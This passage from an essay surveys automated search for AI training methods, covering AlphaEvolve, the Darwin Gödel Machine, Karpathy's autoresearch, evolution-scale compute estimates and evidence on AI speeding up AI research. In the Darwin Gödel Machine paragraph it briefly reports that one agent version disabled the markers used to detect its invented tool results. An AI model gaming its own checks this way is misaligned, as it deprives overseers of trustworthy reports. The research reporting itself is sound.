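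Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, replaced random mutations with suggestions from language models. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. The system found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. It also made a calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1%, so the search slightly improved the recipe for the models it relies on.

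In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues applied search to a coding agent that rewrites its own tools and instructions. They kept an archive of earlier versions, including weak ones that might lead to better ones. Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, rose from 20% to 50%. It improved less without the archive, as Lehman and Stanley would expect. The researchers also found that one version had disabled the markers they used to detect invented tool results, which shows that the search could exploit weaknesses in its own scoring. In *Hyperagents* (2026), some of the same researchers also let the agent edit the procedure that proposes changes, which comes close to Hannun's idea of meta-evolution.

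Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) shows how simple such a search has become. An AI agent edits a program that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the loss falls. In about two days, the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, these cut the time needed to train a larger model to GPT-2's level by 11%.

| Search | What it could change | What people supplied |
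|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | A whole learning program | Basic operations, an outline of the program, the tasks |
| DeepMind's learning rule | How an agent updates itself | The networks, the games and the reward |
| AlphaEvolve | Chosen parts of a program | A first version, a scoring test and pre-trained models |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's tools and instructions | A pre-trained model, coding tests and rules for the archive |
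| autoresearch | Code for training a small model | A working program, a measure of success and a pre-trained agent |

The automated search that started with the least built in mainly rediscovered what people already knew. Most of the other searches improved a system that already worked. Turing hoped that an experimenter who understood a weakness would choose better changes than random mutation would, and language models now choose some of those changes.

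Searches that test each candidate with little compute can also miss improvements whose benefits grow with scale, as the transformer's did. In Davidson's example, which uses made-up numbers, a mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. The method might hardly stand out in a search that tested thousands of candidates at the smaller scale. Testing them all at the larger scale would take 100,000 times as much compute.

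### The price of rerunning evolution

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history had performed. She assumed about 10²¹ animals alive at a time, each with a brain like a tiny worm's that performs about 10⁴ operations a second. That makes 10²⁵ operations a second, over a period on the order of 10¹⁶ seconds:

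10²⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Kaplan. The ratio is therefore at least:

10⁴¹ ÷ 10²⁶ = 10¹⁵

A computer cluster that performed 10²⁶ operations every three months would take 250 trillion years to reach Cotra's total, about 18,000 times the age of the universe.

The estimate is very rough. Trask's figure of more than 10⁵⁰ is at least a billion times higher, mainly because he counted microbes. An engineer could also search much more efficiently than evolution did, by ending hopeless trials early and selecting directly for useful abilities, although direct selection can backfire, as it did in Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments. Even so, the savings would have to be enormous to make the search practical. Hannun argues for investing in artificial evolution because evolution used so much computation,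 but that is also the best reason not to start the search from the beginning of evolution.

Training on human text avoids most of this computation because, as Trask argues, the text already contains results of evolution. It also contains results of a cultural search, in which people tried many notations, proofs, laws and recipes, passed on the ones they found useful and forgot most of the rest. One person writing a thousand words a day would need about 27 million years to produce the ten trillion words in a modern training set. Karpathy's comparison of pre-training to a crude kind of evolution is apt in this sense, but pre-training copies from evolution's products and doesn't repeat the search.

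Most of the search was over before engineers began, so the factor of 10¹⁵ doesn't mean that they are that much better at searching than evolution.

### Does evolution prove that intelligence can be built?

Human intelligence exists, so some physical process can produce it. People often also argue that it can't be very hard to build, since a blind process produced it. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this argument in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They pointed out that observers will always find that evolution produced intelligent life on their own planet, even if that happens on only one planet in 10³⁰.

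The rule for weighing evidence, applied earlier to the brain's complexity, makes this exact:

P(we see success, if intelligence evolves easily) ÷ P(we see success, if it hardly ever evolves)

Given that we are here to look, the probability of observing that intelligence evolved is 1 whether evolving it was easy or hard. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the fact that we evolved is not evidence about the difficulty.

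Philosophers disagree about whether to take our existence as given. The self-indication assumption favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Suppose intelligence evolves on one planet in a thousand under one hypothesis and on one in a trillion under another. In a universe of the same size, the first predicts a billion times as many planets with intelligent life, so this assumption multiplies its odds by a billion. Under the rival self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were a random member of the observers that exist, and the first hypothesis's odds don't rise just because it predicts more of them.

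The answer also affects how much computation a search would need. Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ operations is for one successful run. If only one Earth-like planet in a million reaches human intelligence, repeating the process would take about 10⁴⁷ operations on average.

Shulman and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that the selection effect can't explain. Our existence required intelligence to evolve in our own lineage, but not in any other. Crows and octopuses are not our ancestors, so their abilities are evidence that evolution can produce considerable intelligence from a simple nervous system without extraordinary luck. Their abilities are not evidence about evolution before their lineages split from ours, or about the last step to human-level intelligence, which has happened only once.

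One of those early steps may have been very unlikely. The biologist Nick Lane argues that all complex cells descend from a merger of two simpler ones, that this merger was extremely improbable, and that large animals could not have evolved without it. Hannun notes that multicellular life, by contrast, evolved independently at least 25 times. Engineers can start their search after the merger, so its improbability would not add to the computation they need.

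### AI systems that do AI research

Human research already resembles a search process. Hannun describes papers and software as a lineage in which some architectures and training methods survive and others disappear. AI systems now help propose and test changes. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The company based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work.

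Some of the skills needed for automated search have improved quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Anthropic also compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step matters more for a search than reproducing papers does, because a search requires deciding which experiments are worth running.

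When AI leads a share of the work, the work doesn't necessarily speed up by the same amount. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compares the 26% figure to the automation of programming, where AI wrote nearly all the code at many companies but the benefits to users remained unclear. He expects people to keep doing the tasks that are hard to specify, and therefore to remain a bottleneck. Anthropic's highest level of automation, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at 0%.

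The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, argues that adding AI researchers brings sharply diminishing returns. He cites figures from OpenAI, where researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the relationship were a power law, its exponent would be:

ln 1.6 ÷ ln 124 ≈ 0.1

Each doubling of tokens would then add about 7% to the number of experiments. That number is an imperfect measure, because the extra tokens may have gone into designing better experiments, and the supply of chips limits how many anyone can run. Naam argues more broadly that parallel agents increase speed more than intelligence. The agents can divide up a search through many settings, but he doubts that more copies of the same model will repeatedly produce new concepts. In an earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*,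 he estimated that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some evidence on the other side. METR, an outside evaluation group, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's records and interviewing staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders can't check much of its reasoning,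 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the report relied on.

Naam and METR could both be right, because a company can double its pace while each additional agent contributes less than the one before. Lambert (2026) takes a similar view in *Lossy self-improvement*, arguing that AI improves AI research but that this won't lead to a sudden takeoff. METR's result counts against Naam's September claim that there were no signs of acceleration, but it doesn't show that the acceleration will cause further acceleration.

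### One recipe or a succession of recipes?

If independent searches kept arriving at the same training recipe, that would be good evidence for a single recipe, much as similar circuits in birds and mammals are evidence for a shared solution. As a small example, AutoML-Zero's search arrived at gradient descent. Co-Reyes and colleagues' search arrived at temporal-difference learning, but this is weaker evidence because they had made sure their search could express it.

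In practice, automated search seems to keep replacing one recipe with another. Each of the 20 or so useful changes in Karpathy's experiment produced a slightly different recipe, and a larger model or a new kind of chip may need others. Kaplan's account of rapid algorithmic progress fits this pattern. The cycle of proposing, testing and keeping changes stays much the same, so the lasting recipe may be the search process. That recipe would be short only if we left out the pre-trained models, tests and computers that today's searches depend on.

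Researchers could learn more by running several searches from different architectures and checking whether the results converge. The searches should not all take their suggestions from the same language model, because they might then converge only on the ideas that model suggests most often. Narayanan sees a similar danger for research in general. If everyone relies on the same few models, ideas may become more alike, and a field could explore fewer ideas even while each researcher gets more done.
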